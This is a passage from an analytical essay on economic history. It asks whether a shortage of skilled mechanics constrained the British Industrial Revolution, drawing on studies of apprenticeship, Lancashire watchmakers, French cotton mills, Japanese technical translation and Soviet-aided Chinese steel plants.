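Kedrosky doubts that the fee solves the problem. A good instrument is close to accidental, such as the roughness of the sea floor along the route of a telegraph cable. The number of masters in a county in 1760 was not, because trade or good institutions could have attracted both the masters and, later, the mills. Kedrosky also finds it curious that the estimated effect of skill went up. If the worry is that textiles produced some of the skill, correcting for that should have lowered the estimate.

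The increase may not mean much. The estimate of 3.2 is imprecise, and the true figure could easily be anywhere between about 1 and 5. Counting a few dozen old men is also a noisy way to measure skill. Such noise pulls an ordinary estimate towards zero, so an instrument can raise the estimate just by removing some of it. Kedrosky's first objection is harder to answer. The fee dates from a time when there were few or no cotton mills, so the mills are unlikely to have produced the skill, but something else could still have produced both the skill and the mills.

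According to Kedrosky, the historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson agree that skills were important but think the main cause was overseas commerce, especially the trade in slaves and cotton. This commerce brought raw materials and money to the areas around ports such as Liverpool and Bristol, and the industries that grew up there then needed artisans. Liverpool was also the centre of the Lancashire watch trade, so it is hard to separate the two explanations by comparing counties.

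There is direct evidence that machines also created skill. In VoxEU's *Human capital formation during first industrial revolution*, Alexandra de Pleijt, Alessandro Nuvolari and Jacob Weisdorf sort 2.6 million English male workers of the early nineteenth century into four skill levels and compare these figures with the number of steam engines in each county by 1800. To avoid mistaking cause for effect, they use the coal-bearing rocks under each county, which long predate the engines, as an instrument. Counties with more engines had a smaller share of unskilled workers and a larger share of highly skilled mechanical workers.

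Their instrument, the presence of coal under a county, is closer to random than a watchmaker's fee, but it may not affect the number of mechanics only through steam engines. According to Kelly and colleagues' own history, work with coal, in mines and at forges, had been training people for centuries before steam. A county with coal could therefore have had more mechanics even if nobody had installed an engine.

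Kelly and colleagues accept that skilled artisans and industrialization influenced each other. Textile mills needed so many cast-iron parts that Manchester became the world centre of machine-tool development in the 1820s. This doesn't weaken premise 1, because machines that create work for mechanics still depend on them. But it matters for premise 2, because a shortage of mechanics may not last long if it leads more people to become mechanics.

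### Millwrights and the mills of 1086

The objection about dates is much weaker if the skill existed well before the cotton mills. Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek (2021) looked for its origins in the Middle Ages in *The Wheels of Change*. The Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England in 1086, lists about 5,600 water mills, most of which ground grain. Mokyr and colleagues argue that the millwrights who built and maintained these mills passed their skill on to apprentices in the same places for centuries, and applied it to other machinery when the chance came.

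One study divided England into 325 districts and used eighteenth-century apprenticeship tax records to count the boys learning to be millwrights or wheelwrights between 1710 and 1750. The Domesday Book's count of mills in 1086 covers 298 of the districts. Relative to population, each extra mill in 1086 was associated with 0.12 to 0.15 more of these apprentices over six hundred years later.

The correlation between Domesday mills and eighteenth-century wrights hardly changed when Mokyr and colleagues adjusted for terrain, rainfall, wheat-growing, distance from navigable rivers and other factors. They made these adjustments because geography could explain the correlation: fast rivers stay where they are, so a good place for a mill in 1086 was still a good place for one in 1710. They also used the Black Death, which hit some districts much harder than others and caused people to abandon mills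 whose rivers were as good as ever. Among districts with equally many Domesday mills, those that lost more of their people in the fourteenth century tended to have fewer wrights in the eighteenth.

Mokyr and colleagues divide the numbers of mills and apprentices by the same eighteenth-century population, which could also make the two appear related when they aren't, because a thinly populated district would score high on both. But they divide the number of apprentices in other trades by that population too. The old mills predict where people made cloth and worked iron, which used water-powered machinery, but not the location of trades that used none, so the shared population figure probably doesn't fully explain the relationship.

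The most persuasive evidence comes from worsted, a cloth of combed wool. Unlike other woollen cloth, it did not have to be thickened in a fulling mill, where water-driven hammers pounded the cloth, and before 1750 its makers showed no preference for districts with old mills. When worsted spinning mechanised, the industry moved to those districts. Mokyr and colleagues think it moved to be near mechanics, but some of the new machines ran on water, so the rivers may also have attracted it.

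Mokyr and colleagues say that they do not explain the location of the Industrial Revolution, since their figures for apprentices stop in 1750. They also cite the historian Gillian Cookson, who found that millwrights seldom built whole textile machines and may have been too busy to do so. The study does give a reason to think that mechanical skill was concentrated in particular places before there were cotton mills to attract it. Joel Mokyr co-wrote this study, the county study and the study of 759 mechanics, so this one is not an independent check on the county study.

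### High wages, cheap coal and the habit of improvement

Robert Allen attributes Britain's lead to prices. British wages were high compared with the cost of coal and machinery, so it paid employers to develop machines that burned coal and saved labour. In countries with cheaper labour, the same machines would have cost more than they saved, so employers there adopted them only after the British had improved them enough to be profitable at local prices.

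Kelly and colleagues regard their wage result as strong evidence against Allen, because the mills went to the counties with the lowest wages. They also doubt that coal mattered as a source of power for the early mills. In 1800 steam engines spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton, and water still supplied about 70% of Britain's industrial power. They think coal mattered mainly as a source of heat. Keeping a large furnace evenly hot for days was difficult, especially because coal varies a great deal, and generations of furnacemen learned the "knacks" of doing it with their local coal. They therefore include coal among the reasons Britain had its skilled metalworkers.

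A comparison between English counties can't really settle the argument with Allen, which is about Britain and the Continent. Lancashire wages may have been low for England but still high, relative to the price of coal, by French standards. Kedrosky acknowledges this possibility but doesn't recommend arguing for it, because he thinks Allen's account has worse problems. Several historians have produced evidence that Allen's British wage figures are mistaken. In earlier work, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda also argued that British workers were better fed and better trained than French ones and got more done, so high wages didn't make their labour expensive. Only 3.7% of British patentees gave saving labour as their aim. Meisenzahl and Mokyr concede that high wages may have steered inventors towards saving labour, but deny that wages explain why there was so much invention.

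Even if Allen is right, his argument does not refute Premise 1, because high wages give an employer a reason to want a machine, but somebody still has to build it.

The historian Anton Howes puts more weight on attitudes. Howes argues that people became inventors because they caught an "improving mentality" from other inventors, a habit of looking at anything and asking how to make it better. Many of them improved industries in which they had no training, as Arkwright the wigmaker and Cartwright the clergyman did. Meisenzahl and Mokyr accept a similar idea when they describe a "mechanical culture", in which manufacturers talked about science in clubs and coffeehouses and some engineers refused on principle to patent their work.

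The two views are hard to separate because people who want to improve machines usually learn how they work. If Howes is right, skill was often a result of the wish to improve things, and counting apprenticeships makes skill look like the cause. That is a good objection to crediting skill with Britain's inventiveness. It is weaker for implementers, because a mill that needed forty identical frames needed people who could cut gears, whether or not they wanted to improve anything.

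### Where industry went, and how fast the country grew

If a mill owner built in West Yorkshire rather than Gloucestershire because the mechanics were there, the county figures count this as an effect of skill, even if Britain would have had the same number of mills either way. An elasticity of 2 therefore doesn't mean that doubling the number of mechanics everywhere would have quadrupled the British textile industry. The industry's total size might have depended on how much raw cotton arrived at Liverpool or on foreign demand for cloth, with the mechanics affecting only which county got the work.

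Showing that skill determined how fast a country industrialised would require comparing Britain with countries that had fewer mechanics. Kedrosky makes this criticism too, but still prefers some version of the mechanics thesis to any other economic explanation of why the Industrial Revolution was British. The existing evidence on other countries is mostly testimony and migration. Foreign visitors praised British workmen, Parliament banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824, and French manufacturers recruited them anyway. This suggests that people at the time thought British mechanics were better, but we can't infer from it how much faster France would have industrialised with more of them.

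Mokyr argues that a modest British advantage could have mattered a great deal. If people's mechanical ability follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and building a steam engine takes a score of 140, then raising the average by 1% increases the number of people able to build one by about half. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has measured the mechanical ability of eighteenth-century Britons and Frenchmen, and engine builders needed years of training as well as ability.

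National growth was also slow by later standards. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, quoted in the essay *Was the Industrial Revolution The Industrial Revolution?*, describes the period as one of "gradual acceleration" in labour productivity. Meisenzahl and Mokyr attribute the slow growth of income per person mainly to rapid population growth, bad weather and war. The new industries were also very small to begin with. A shortage of mechanics could also have contributed to the slow pace.

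Pay is a better guide to whether mechanics were scarce. If a shortage of mechanics had been holding back the whole country, employers should have bid up their wages relative to those of labourers. Individual firms did compete for them. Boulton and Watt kept losing millwrights to higher offers, and customers waited a long time for engines that then proved unreliable. But Mokyr finds no nationwide rise in the extra pay that skilled workers earned, and concludes that the supply of mechanics kept up with demand in the longer run. On that reading, the Industrial Revolution could not have happened without mechanics, but for most of the period a shortage of them did not limit its speed.

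## How fast the supply of skill can grow

Mokyr's evidence on pay casts doubt on premise 2, that the supply of skilled people grows slowly. The premise sounds plausible because training took years and a master could teach only a few people at a time.

### Seven years with a master

Most formal training in a craft was by apprenticeship. At the English system's peak, up to a third of teenage boys were apprentices, according to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today* (2025), a notice of the historian Patrick Wallis's book *The Market for Skill*. A boy's family signed a contract with a master, usually when the boy was about fourteen. The master promised to teach him the trade and usually to house and feed him. In return, the boy promised to work for the master and keep his trade secrets, and the family often paid a fee. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 set the term at seven years.

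Masters did little formal teaching. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) describes how new apprentices cleaned the shop and made deliveries, and only later worked with expensive materials. They learned mainly by watching and copying, which one historian of apprentices called "stealing with their eyes". While they learned, they wasted materials and got in the way, which cost the master money.

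Apprenticeship fees varied by trade. *Flexible Supply of Apprenticeship in the British Industrial Revolution* (Ben Zeev, Mokyr and van der Beek, 2017) puts the average fee in the eighteenth century at about £27, and the average for lawyers at over £100. Boys who paid no fee covered the cost of their training with their labour. In Augsburg, Germany, masters often took big, strong apprentices for free and charged small, weak ones more.

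This arrangement dealt with a problem that discourages many employers from training workers. A mill that trains a mechanic at its own expense may lose him to a rival that pays more. An apprentice gave his master money and work in exchange for training, so the master lost less when the apprentice left.

Learning a trade probably took less than seven years in many cases. On the Continent, apprenticeships normally lasted three or four years. In late seventeenth-century London, many apprentices left early, often by agreement, and a court released others fairly easily. Some may have left half-trained, but Adam Smith also thought craft skills needed no "long course of instruction".

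### The arithmetic of apprenticeship

Suppose every master trains one apprentice per seven-year term, every apprentice then becomes a master, and nobody retires. A hundred masters become 200 after seven years and 400 after fourteen. If each master trains two apprentices at a time, the number triples every seven years, so it doubles about every 4.4 years (7 × log 2 ÷ log 3).

Retirement slows this growth only a little. If masters work for 35 years and their ages are evenly spread at the start, 20 of the first hundred retire in each seven-year term. If each master trains one apprentice per term, the hundred become 180, then 340, then 660 after 21 years, compared with 800 if nobody retired. In a trade that grows this fast, most masters are young and few retire each term, so the doubling time settles at about 7.2 years.

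Halving the length of training increases the supply of mechanics faster than doubling the number of apprentices does. If boys could learn the trade in three and a half years, one apprentice per master would be enough to double the number of mechanics every three and a half years. Shorter training also brings the first new mechanics sooner, because boys who start today add nothing to the number of trained mechanics until they finish, however many of them there are.

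Real masters trained far fewer people than this. More than 90% of those in Ben Zeev and colleagues' records took only one apprentice in their career. A master who trains only one apprentice just replaces himself, so the trade doesn't grow. The records come from a tax on apprenticeship fees, so they probably miss apprentices who paid nothing, but they still suggest that most masters could have trained several more people than they did.

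Some guilds, the associations that controlled particular trades, kept the number of apprentices down by limiting how many a master could have at once or making him wait before taking another. A compulsory wait of seven years between apprentices would lengthen the doubling time in the simple case from seven years to about ten. English guilds had lost most of their power to enforce such rules by the eighteenth century.

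### What happened when demand rose

Ben Zeev and colleagues used the tax records to test how easily the apprenticeship system could expand. The records list 464,408 apprenticeships between 1710 and 1805, with the fee for each. A rush of boys into a trade should push fees up sharply if masters willing to teach are scarce, but hardly at all if more masters will teach for slightly more money.

A 1% increase in the number of apprentices raised apprenticeship fees by only 0.15 to 0.2%. In the 1750s, the number of new apprentices in the machine-making trades more than tripled, while their fees rose by less than 20% and later fell back. Few masters ever took a second apprentice, so the growth seems to have come from masters who would otherwise have taken none. The total number of apprentices changed much less than their distribution between trades, so some boys who learned to make machines would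 probably have learned another trade a generation earlier.

High fees also discourage families, so the researchers needed changes in the number of apprentices that were unrelated to the number of masters. They used death rates, because smallpox killed mainly children under ten, and a bad year left fewer boys to apprentice about five years later. The method is imperfect, because a poor harvest could raise the death rate and also ruin some masters. But a separate analysis of how apprenticeships changed after new textile inventions gave a similar result. After a typical burst of invention, the number of new apprentices in machine and instrument making was up about 17% at its peak four years later, while fees never rose by more than about 1.5%. *Skill Choice and Skill Complementarity in Eighteenth Century England*, which covers 1710 to 1772, also found that apprenticeships increased in response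 to inventions, most strongly in the highly skilled mechanical trades.

This is good evidence against premise 2 over a decade or more, but weaker evidence over shorter periods. The fee is the price of starting to learn, and a mill owner who needed a mechanic in 1755 got no help from a boy who would finish his apprenticeship in 1762. Low fees could also mean that boys weren't learning much. Ben Zeev and colleagues admit that their figures alone can't rule this out, but the foreign demand for British mechanics counts against it.

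### The Lancashire watchmakers

An employer who couldn't wait seven years could hire someone from a related trade. The best source was south-west Lancashire, where families around Prescot made watch parts and watchmaking tools in cottage workshops. Cummins and Ó Gráda (2019), in *Artisanal Skills, Watchmaking, and the Industrial Revolution*, traced how these people learned their trade and where their skills went.

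Training became narrower as the industry grew. Before 1750, about half of the Lancashire apprentices in the watch trade signed up to become watchmakers. By 1780–1809 only a fifth did, and the rest learned to make one part, such as springs or pinions (small toothed wheels), or one kind of tool. Learning to make springs presumably took less time than learning to make a whole watch, yet most contracts still specified seven years. This suggests that the length of the term depended more on custom than on the difficulty of the work.

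Most of the watchmakers may never have served a formal apprenticeship. Cummins and Ó Gráda compared grooms' occupations in marriage registers with the tax list of apprentices, and found only a minority of the watchmakers in both. The numbers are small, but many of the men missing from the tax list shared a surname with a registered watchmaker, so they had probably learned from relatives. A family could therefore add to the supply of skill without a contract, a fee or a fixed term.

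The industry also restricted its own supply of skilled workers. Lancashire kept women out of watchmaking almost entirely until late in the industry's history, perhaps to protect men's wages, while Swiss competitors employed them. This kept nearly half of the potential workforce from learning the trade, however quickly it could be taught.

Some watchmaking skills carried over to building machines. John Wyke, a watchmaker and file cutter from near Prescot, made tools for James Watt in about 1760 and later helped Matthew Boulton develop a lathe. Peter Stubs made fine files for watchmakers, and by 1815 his son was making much larger ones for building machines. The change must have required much new equipment and retraining, but the family managed it within a generation. Cummins and Ó Gráda conclude that toolmaking and experience with good steel were more useful to other industries than watchmaking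 itself. They also cite the historian Gillian Cookson's caution that clockmakers mattered most in the early decades. The engineers who later made the main improvements to lathes and planing machines had no connection with clockmaking.

Hiring from another trade is quick, but it only moves skill around. In 1791 Rennie complained that the cotton trade had taken London's clockmakers. Kelly and colleagues quote another of his letters from that year. Boulton had begged to borrow one man for nine days, and Rennie refused because Danish and American recruiters had taken some of his best workmen, leaving him to make foremen of men "scarcely fit to be hindmen".

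### Who could learn from whom

Training more people does not by itself spread the best methods. If every apprentice learns only what his master knows, a better way of hardening steel may stay in one workshop for generations. De la Croix and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the rules of apprenticeship determine how fast knowledge spreads.

Each craftsman in the model has a cost of production, and better craftsmen have lower costs. The average cost is 1/k, where k stands for the state of knowledge in the trade. An apprentice can't tell how good a master is without working for him. If he works for m masters picked at random, he copies the best of them, whose cost will on average be 1/(mk). He then has an idea of his own, which he uses if it is better still. The next generation's knowledge, k′, is

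k′ = (m + ν)k,

where ν measures how good new ideas are compared with what craftsmen already know. If each boy has one master and nobody has a useful idea, then m is 1, ν is 0 and knowledge never grows.

A master could accept an apprentice, use his labour and teach him nothing, so a boy could learn outside his immediate family only if something stopped masters from cheating. In a clan, or extended family, relatives would punish a master who cheated. Elsewhere a guild or a court could punish him. De la Croix and colleagues calculated how fast productivity would grow under each arrangement.

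| Arrangement | Whom an apprentice learns from | Average number of masters | Productivity growth per 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | His parent | 1.00 | 0.29% |
| Clan | Relatives in the same trade | 1.06 | 0.30% |
| Guild | Any master, but the guild limits places | 1.06 | 2.14% |
| Market | Any master, with courts enforcing contracts | 1.08 | 2.87% |

The clan does hardly better than the family because uncles and cousins learned much the same things from the same people. A guild with the same number of masters per apprentice does far better because a master from another family is likely to know something new. De la Croix and colleagues think this helps explain why Europe, where most apprentices trained with strangers, overtook China, where training usually stayed within the clan. According to *The Market for Skill*, young people in England travelled to London and other growing cities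 to train, and many later took their skills to the provinces.

The percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, because De la Croix and colleagues had to assume some of the numbers behind them and chose the cost of training so that the guild and the clan would have equal numbers of masters. They also assumed that an apprentice can copy his best master perfectly. This assumption is reasonable for a trick with steel that anyone can use after seeing it, but less reasonable for a hand skill that takes years of practice.

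Even the market's growth of 2.87% per generation is only about 0.1% a year. Cummins and Ó Gráda cite an estimate that productivity in English watchmaking grew by nearly 1% a year in the eighteenth century. This suggests that specialisation and better tools raised productivity much more than exposure to a second master did.

### Building the skill into the tool

Employers could also reduce the skill a job required. A turner on an old lathe held the cutting tool by hand and pressed it against the spinning metal, so the accuracy of the part depended on his strength and touch. A slide rest clamps the tool and moves it along a straight track when the operator turns a handle. The operator still decides how deep to cut, but no longer has to hold the tool steady.

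A screw-cutting lathe does the same for screw threads. Gears connect the spinning workpiece to a long master screw, which pulls the tool along a fixed distance with each turn. The gears and the master screw determine the spacing of the thread, and the operator can alter that spacing by swapping the gears. The planing machine that Richard Roberts built in 1817 cut flat surfaces in metal, which workers had previously chiselled and filed by hand. According to Kelly and colleagues, builders had used wood for machine parts wherever they could until Roberts's machine made iron plates affordable.

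Standard gauges replaced some of the judgement needed to check work. A worker can test a shaft with two holes, one slightly too large and one slightly too small, and accept it if it enters only the first. Earlier toolmakers relied almost entirely on experience. When the Stubs firm began making machine files, it was still "largely a matter of opinion" which of two files was better. In 1841 the engineer Joseph Whitworth proposed standard sizes and shapes for screw threads, so that a nut from one workshop would fit a bolt from another without a fitter to adjust them.

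These tools needed skilled workers of their own. Someone had to make the master screw, and any error in it would reappear in every screw the lathe cut. Others had to sharpen and set the cutting tools, make the gauges and repair the machines. But one good toolmaker could now improve the work of everyone who used his lathes, and workshops could build lathes faster than masters could train turners.

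The toolmakers still learned from one another in the old way. Joseph Bramah, a London toolmaker, trained Henry Maudslay, who built a famous screw-cutting lathe in 1797 and went on to train some of the best engineers of the next century. A Frenchman called Senot had made a screw-cutting lathe a few years before Maudslay, but nobody in France developed it, just as nobody there had developed Vaucanson's slide rest.

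It is hard to say how much skilled labour the new tools saved overall. Kelly and colleagues think historians have exaggerated the idea that Americans developed machine tools to replace expensive craftsmen. The tools made particular tasks easier, but the VoxEU study of steam engines suggests that more machines also meant more work for mechanics.

Reorganising the work helped too. Boulton and Watt, whose craftsmen were often not skilled enough, began making engines in a standard range of sizes. Each worker did a narrower job, and the firm could keep spare parts in stock.

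### A hard limit or a rising cost?

For an engine builder in 1791, the shortage of skill was a hard limit for months or even years. A firm couldn't quickly get another good millwright trained by spending more, and if it outbid its rivals for one, it left them short. Over ten or twenty years, skill was closer to an expensive input. Higher demand drew more boys into the mechanical trades at nearly the same fee, men moved over from watchmaking, and better tools made some of the work easier.

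Premise 2 is therefore true in the short run and mostly false in the long run, at least for Britain. What counts as the long run depends on how fast demand grows. British industry needed more mechanics every decade, but they were such a small part of the workforce that the country could keep adding more without running out of boys to train. But a hundredfold increase would have taken at least 46 years with one apprentice per master, and about 29 with two.

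Binder estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year. If such an economy still needed skilled mechanics in proportion to its output, it would need about 128 times as many after seven years. Traditional apprenticeship, with one apprentice per master, would only have doubled their number in that time.

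## Does know-how travel only with people, or also on paper?

Apprentices learned by working beside a master, which fits premise 3, that practical know-how passes mainly from person to person. But few masters wrote anything down, so apprentices had little else to learn from. Technology transfer between countries is a better test, because foreign buyers sometimes had the machines, drawings or books without the people who knew how to use them.

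### Keeping artisans at home

British governments tried to keep both people and paper in the country. An act of 1718 made it a crime to recruit craftsmen for work abroad. Later acts, most of them passed between 1774 and 1786, banned the export of tools and machines for textiles and metalworking. A notice of the penalties in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, also covered "Models or Plans" of such machines and offered half of each fine to whoever brought the case. In 1799 Parliament extended the rules on recruiting to coal miners.

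Artisans left anyway. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated enforcement, and concluded that the policy became increasingly hard to enforce. One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, reached Boston with his cutlery tools. When American customs officers asked whether he had sworn a false oath to leave England, he replied with a line from an old satirical poem, to the effect that an oath belongs to the person who imposes it.

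In May 1824 a parliamentary committee reported that many able artisans had gone abroad despite the laws against it. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary proceedings, the committee thought stopping them "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Some emigrants wanted to come home but stayed away because they wrongly believed that leaving had made them criminals, so the laws kept some skilled men working for Britain's competitors. Parliament lifted the ban on emigration that year. The committee put off the question of machinery, and the ban on exporting it lasted until 1843. Nobody knows how many artisans the laws deterred, because those who decided not to emigrate left no record of it.

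Know-how that travels only with people can still travel quickly if the right person emigrates. Samuel Slater had served an apprenticeship at a Derbyshire mill that used Arkwright's spinning machines, and in 1789 he sailed for the United States without any drawings. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned machines that local mechanics had copied from Arkwright's, but nobody could get them to work properly. With help from local craftsmen, Slater had a set running by the end of 1790.

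Metalworking with coal was harder to transfer. The historian John Harris studied French attempts to copy it in the eighteenth century. French officials sent observers to British works, collected descriptions and hired British workers, often with disappointing results. French furnacemen had learned their trade on wood and charcoal. To use coal, they had to learn which kind suited which job, how to build a furnace for it and how to judge the metal by eye. The British workmen who knew these things could seldom explain them. Hiring one worker was rarely enough, because a steelmaker also relied on people who could make the right crucibles and firebricks. France also had less cheap coal than Britain, so a lack of skill was only part of the problem.

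### Mills that nobody knew how to run

Despite Britain's ban on exporting machinery, French workshops built mechanised spinning machines from British blueprints. Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, used government surveys to compare French cotton mills in 1806 and around 1840. Productivity rose by 82%, or about 1.8% a year, although the mills had already mechanised by 1806. Most of the increase came from the worst mills closing and new owners opening better ones.

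Metallurgy and paper milling also adopted new British technology in these years, and their productivity rose by 68% and 33%. Both weak and strong plants improved, so the gains did not come simply from the worst plants closing. Juhász and colleagues attribute the difference from spinning to how each industry had worked before. Papermakers and ironmasters had run large plants for centuries, whereas spinners had worked at home, so people had to learn how to run a spinning factory.

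Mill owners had to work out how to bring power and daylight to every floor, how to make the building withstand the shaking of the machines, and how to move cotton smoothly from one machine to the next. They also had to find a way to pay people whose pace depended on the machinery and on one another. Early French mills varied so much in shape and number of floors that their owners seem to have chosen almost at random. Later mills were much more alike.

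Juhász and colleagues found two signs that owners were learning from other people's mills. In the early years, newer mills outperformed older ones, even after allowing for their newer machines. If running the machines had been the hard part, the older mills should have been ahead. Mills close to a productive mill also did better than those further away, though this pattern had disappeared by 1840.

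Some of this know-how certainly travelled with people. A firm in Toulouse recruited English engineers despite the ban. After they finished its mill, some went to work for other local owners and others set up their own mills nearby. Written instructions were little help, because British writers didn't start describing the best methods in manuals until the 1830s.

The slow improvement is still weak evidence for premise 3, because the British were experimenting too and settled on a standard kind of cotton mill only around 1830. A French owner who hired the best manager in Manchester in 1806 would have got someone still guessing about much of the job. Some British solutions also didn't suit France, where mills mostly ran on water power in the countryside and could be lower and more spread out. The French mills mainly show how long it can take to discover know-how that nobody has yet.

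### Japan's technical library

By the 1870s the technology of the early Industrial Revolution was old, and Europeans had written a great deal about it. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages and found that 84% of those available in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71 to choose from, and Japanese readers were hardly better off.

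Japan's translators had no words for much of what the books described. They had to create new words and agree on them, or each translator would have used a different term for the same engine part. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile English–Japanese dictionaries. Translators made new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese people already knew. A telegraph, for example, became *denshin*, or "electric message". The Institute published a small dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one followed in 1871. The number of new words entering Japanese each year rose from about 100 to more than 1,000.

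The state also paid for most of the translating. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein found that 74% of the people they traced who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for a translation that a rival could paraphrase as soon as it came out. Japan's national library holds 706 Japanese technical books published by the end of 1880 and 2,823 published by the end of 1890. By then, only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

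Japan's exports shifted towards manufactured goods soon afterwards. In 1883, twenty-five years after the country opened to trade, these goods made up only about a fifth of exports. Their share tripled by 1896 and stayed at around 60% until the Second World War. No other economy in the study had as large a rise between 1880 and 1910.

### Which industries had the most to learn?

Much else was changing in Japan, so the rise in exports might have had nothing to do with books. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein therefore asked whether growth was fastest in the industries that stood to gain most from British technology. They couldn't answer this by counting translations for each industry, because translators may have favoured industries that were going to succeed anyway.

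They compared two sets of English texts instead. One was a collection of 460 technical manuals, most of them from the middle of the nineteenth century, which explained how to make the products of each industry. The other was a set of summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set into a vector, a list with one number for every word or pair of words, and gave more weight to words that few of the texts used. An industry's British Patent Relevance (BPR) is

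BPRᵢ = (P · Mᵢ) / (‖P‖ × ‖Mᵢ‖),

where P is the vector for the patents and Mᵢ is the vector for the manuals of industry i. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 0 if the texts have no words in common and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

Suppose only the words "spindle" and "hearth" counted. If the patents used "spindle" three times and "hearth" once, a yarn manual used "spindle" four times and "hearth" once, and a charcoal manual used "hearth" five times and "spindle" never, yarn would score 0.997 and charcoal 0.32. Real scores are much lower because the texts contain so many different words. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, while charcoal, spices and lead scored about 0.01.

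The table shows how much faster an industry grew each year, between about 1880 and 1910, than one whose score was one standard deviation lower. The researchers inferred productivity from trade patterns.

| Where | Extra export growth per year | Extra productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 percentage points | +1.2 percentage points |
| Places speaking English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 | +0.1 |
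| Everywhere else | −7.0 | −0.3 |

The effect in Japan is very large, although the score explains only about 11% of the variation in export growth between Japanese industries. In most countries without many technical books, the industries with the most to learn from Britain fell behind, which fits the idea that people there couldn't get the knowledge. But in the countries with the most books, a high score made almost no difference. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein think the effect was bigger in Japan because it had more catching up to do. That is plausible, but most of the evidence for a strong positive effect of books still comes from Japan.

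The timing in Japan supports their case. Between 1875 and 1880, exports grew more slowly in high-scoring industries than in others, as they did in much of the rest of the world. The pattern reversed around 1890, and by 1895 high-scoring industries were clearly ahead. That was 37 years after Japan opened to trade and 27 years after the Meiji government began its political reforms. The result also holds if the researchers leave out textiles or use American patents instead of British ones.

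### The teachers behind the books

A high score means that an industry could gain a lot from British technology, but a cotton mill would have the same score whether it learned from a book, an imported machine or an instructor from Lancashire. The case for books therefore depends heavily on timing, and Japan was also acquiring teachers at the time.

One of the government's buyers had advised bringing home "a live machine", meaning a foreign instructor, as well as a dead one. The government hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, who worked a total of 9,506 years, or about four years each. More than half of this time went to schools and colleges or to the ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other public works. The government founded the Imperial College of Engineering in 1871, and a young Scottish engineer, Henry Dyer, became its head. The college taught in English from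 British manuals, so its students could read the originals. They also spent long periods working in mines and companies.

The government's hiring of foreigners had peaked by 1875, and the students they taught in the 1870s would have been starting their careers in the 1880s, just as the translated books became plentiful. Ordinary school attendance also rose, from about 40% of eligible boys in 1874 to over 90% in 1890. It is hard to tell from the dates whether the books, the foreign teachers or the schools made the difference, and they probably depended on one another. Juhász and colleagues accept that books cannot teach everything and give the example of a master spinner whose hand movements nobody could fully describe.

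Japan's first modern cotton mill needed both a book and foreign engineers. The lord of Satsuma, in the south-west, showed an English book on cotton spinning to his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu. Ishikawa could read Dutch but not English, so the book had to be translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord had hired him. The book gave them the plan, but the machines came from Lancashire, along with British engineers to install them and train the workers.

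Japanese craftsmen could sometimes manage with a book alone. In 1850, while the country was still closed to Western engineers, the domain of Saga built a furnace for casting iron cannon from a Dutch book about a gun foundry. Local founders already knew how to cast metal, and local potters knew how to make heat-resistant bricks. The first guns failed, and it took many attempts to make sound ones. The book was enough because its readers had related skills and could keep trying. It is unclear how much such skills contributed to the growth of the 1880s and 1890s, when cotton mills needed different ones.

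### Chinese steel plants with and without teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build large industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects. They included 304 steel plants, each meant to copy a Soviet one. Each plant was supposed to run on old Chinese equipment until it received modern machinery and the blueprints for it. Soviet experts would then spend about three years training the plant's engineers, supervisors and technicians.

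Much of the aid arrived late or not at all. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed machinery on the Soviet side, and interpreters took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Then the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither.

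Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, used these accidents to separate the effects of the machinery and the training. They found that before any aid arrived, the three groups of plants had similar output, quality and workforces, and their output had been following similar trends. This suggests that officials had not simply sent the experts to the most promising plants. Plants that later got aid were also no closer to coal than the others and had not been promised more coal.

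Plants that received only machinery did no better than unaided plants for the first two years. After seven years they produced 12% more steel, but this advantage shrank and was no longer detectable after 20 years. Plants that also received training pulled steadily ahead of those with machinery alone. They produced 7.9% more after two years, 19.1% more after 20 years and 48.7% more after 40 years. The productivity gap grew in much the same way, reaching 46.4% after 40 years.

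Three plants, at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, were meant to be identical copies of a blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. The experts trained the staff at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan, and fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan. The steel specialist Gardner Clark visited all three in the early 1960s. Baotou was making high-quality steel under systematic controls. At Tangshan, which had the same modern furnace, workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", and much of the output was scrap. Taiyuan was still using its old equipment.

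The gap kept growing because the trained plants kept learning. They set up training schools and research laboratories. In the 1960s they were much more likely to adopt a new process that blew oxygen through molten iron, and later they replaced their ageing Soviet equipment with more modern casting machinery. Plants that had received only machinery were no more likely than unaided plants to do either. After China opened to Western trade in 1978, the trained plants exported about a third more steel to the West than those with machinery alone.

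### Why did paper do so little in China?

The Chinese result seems to contradict the Japanese one. China was also producing technical books quickly, many of them translations from Russian. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein count about 1,000 in 1950 and over 30,000 by the early 1960s, roughly ten times as many as Japan had in 1890. Tangshan also had the blueprints for its machinery. Its engineers were much like the physicists who had read everything about the TEA laser and couldn't build one.

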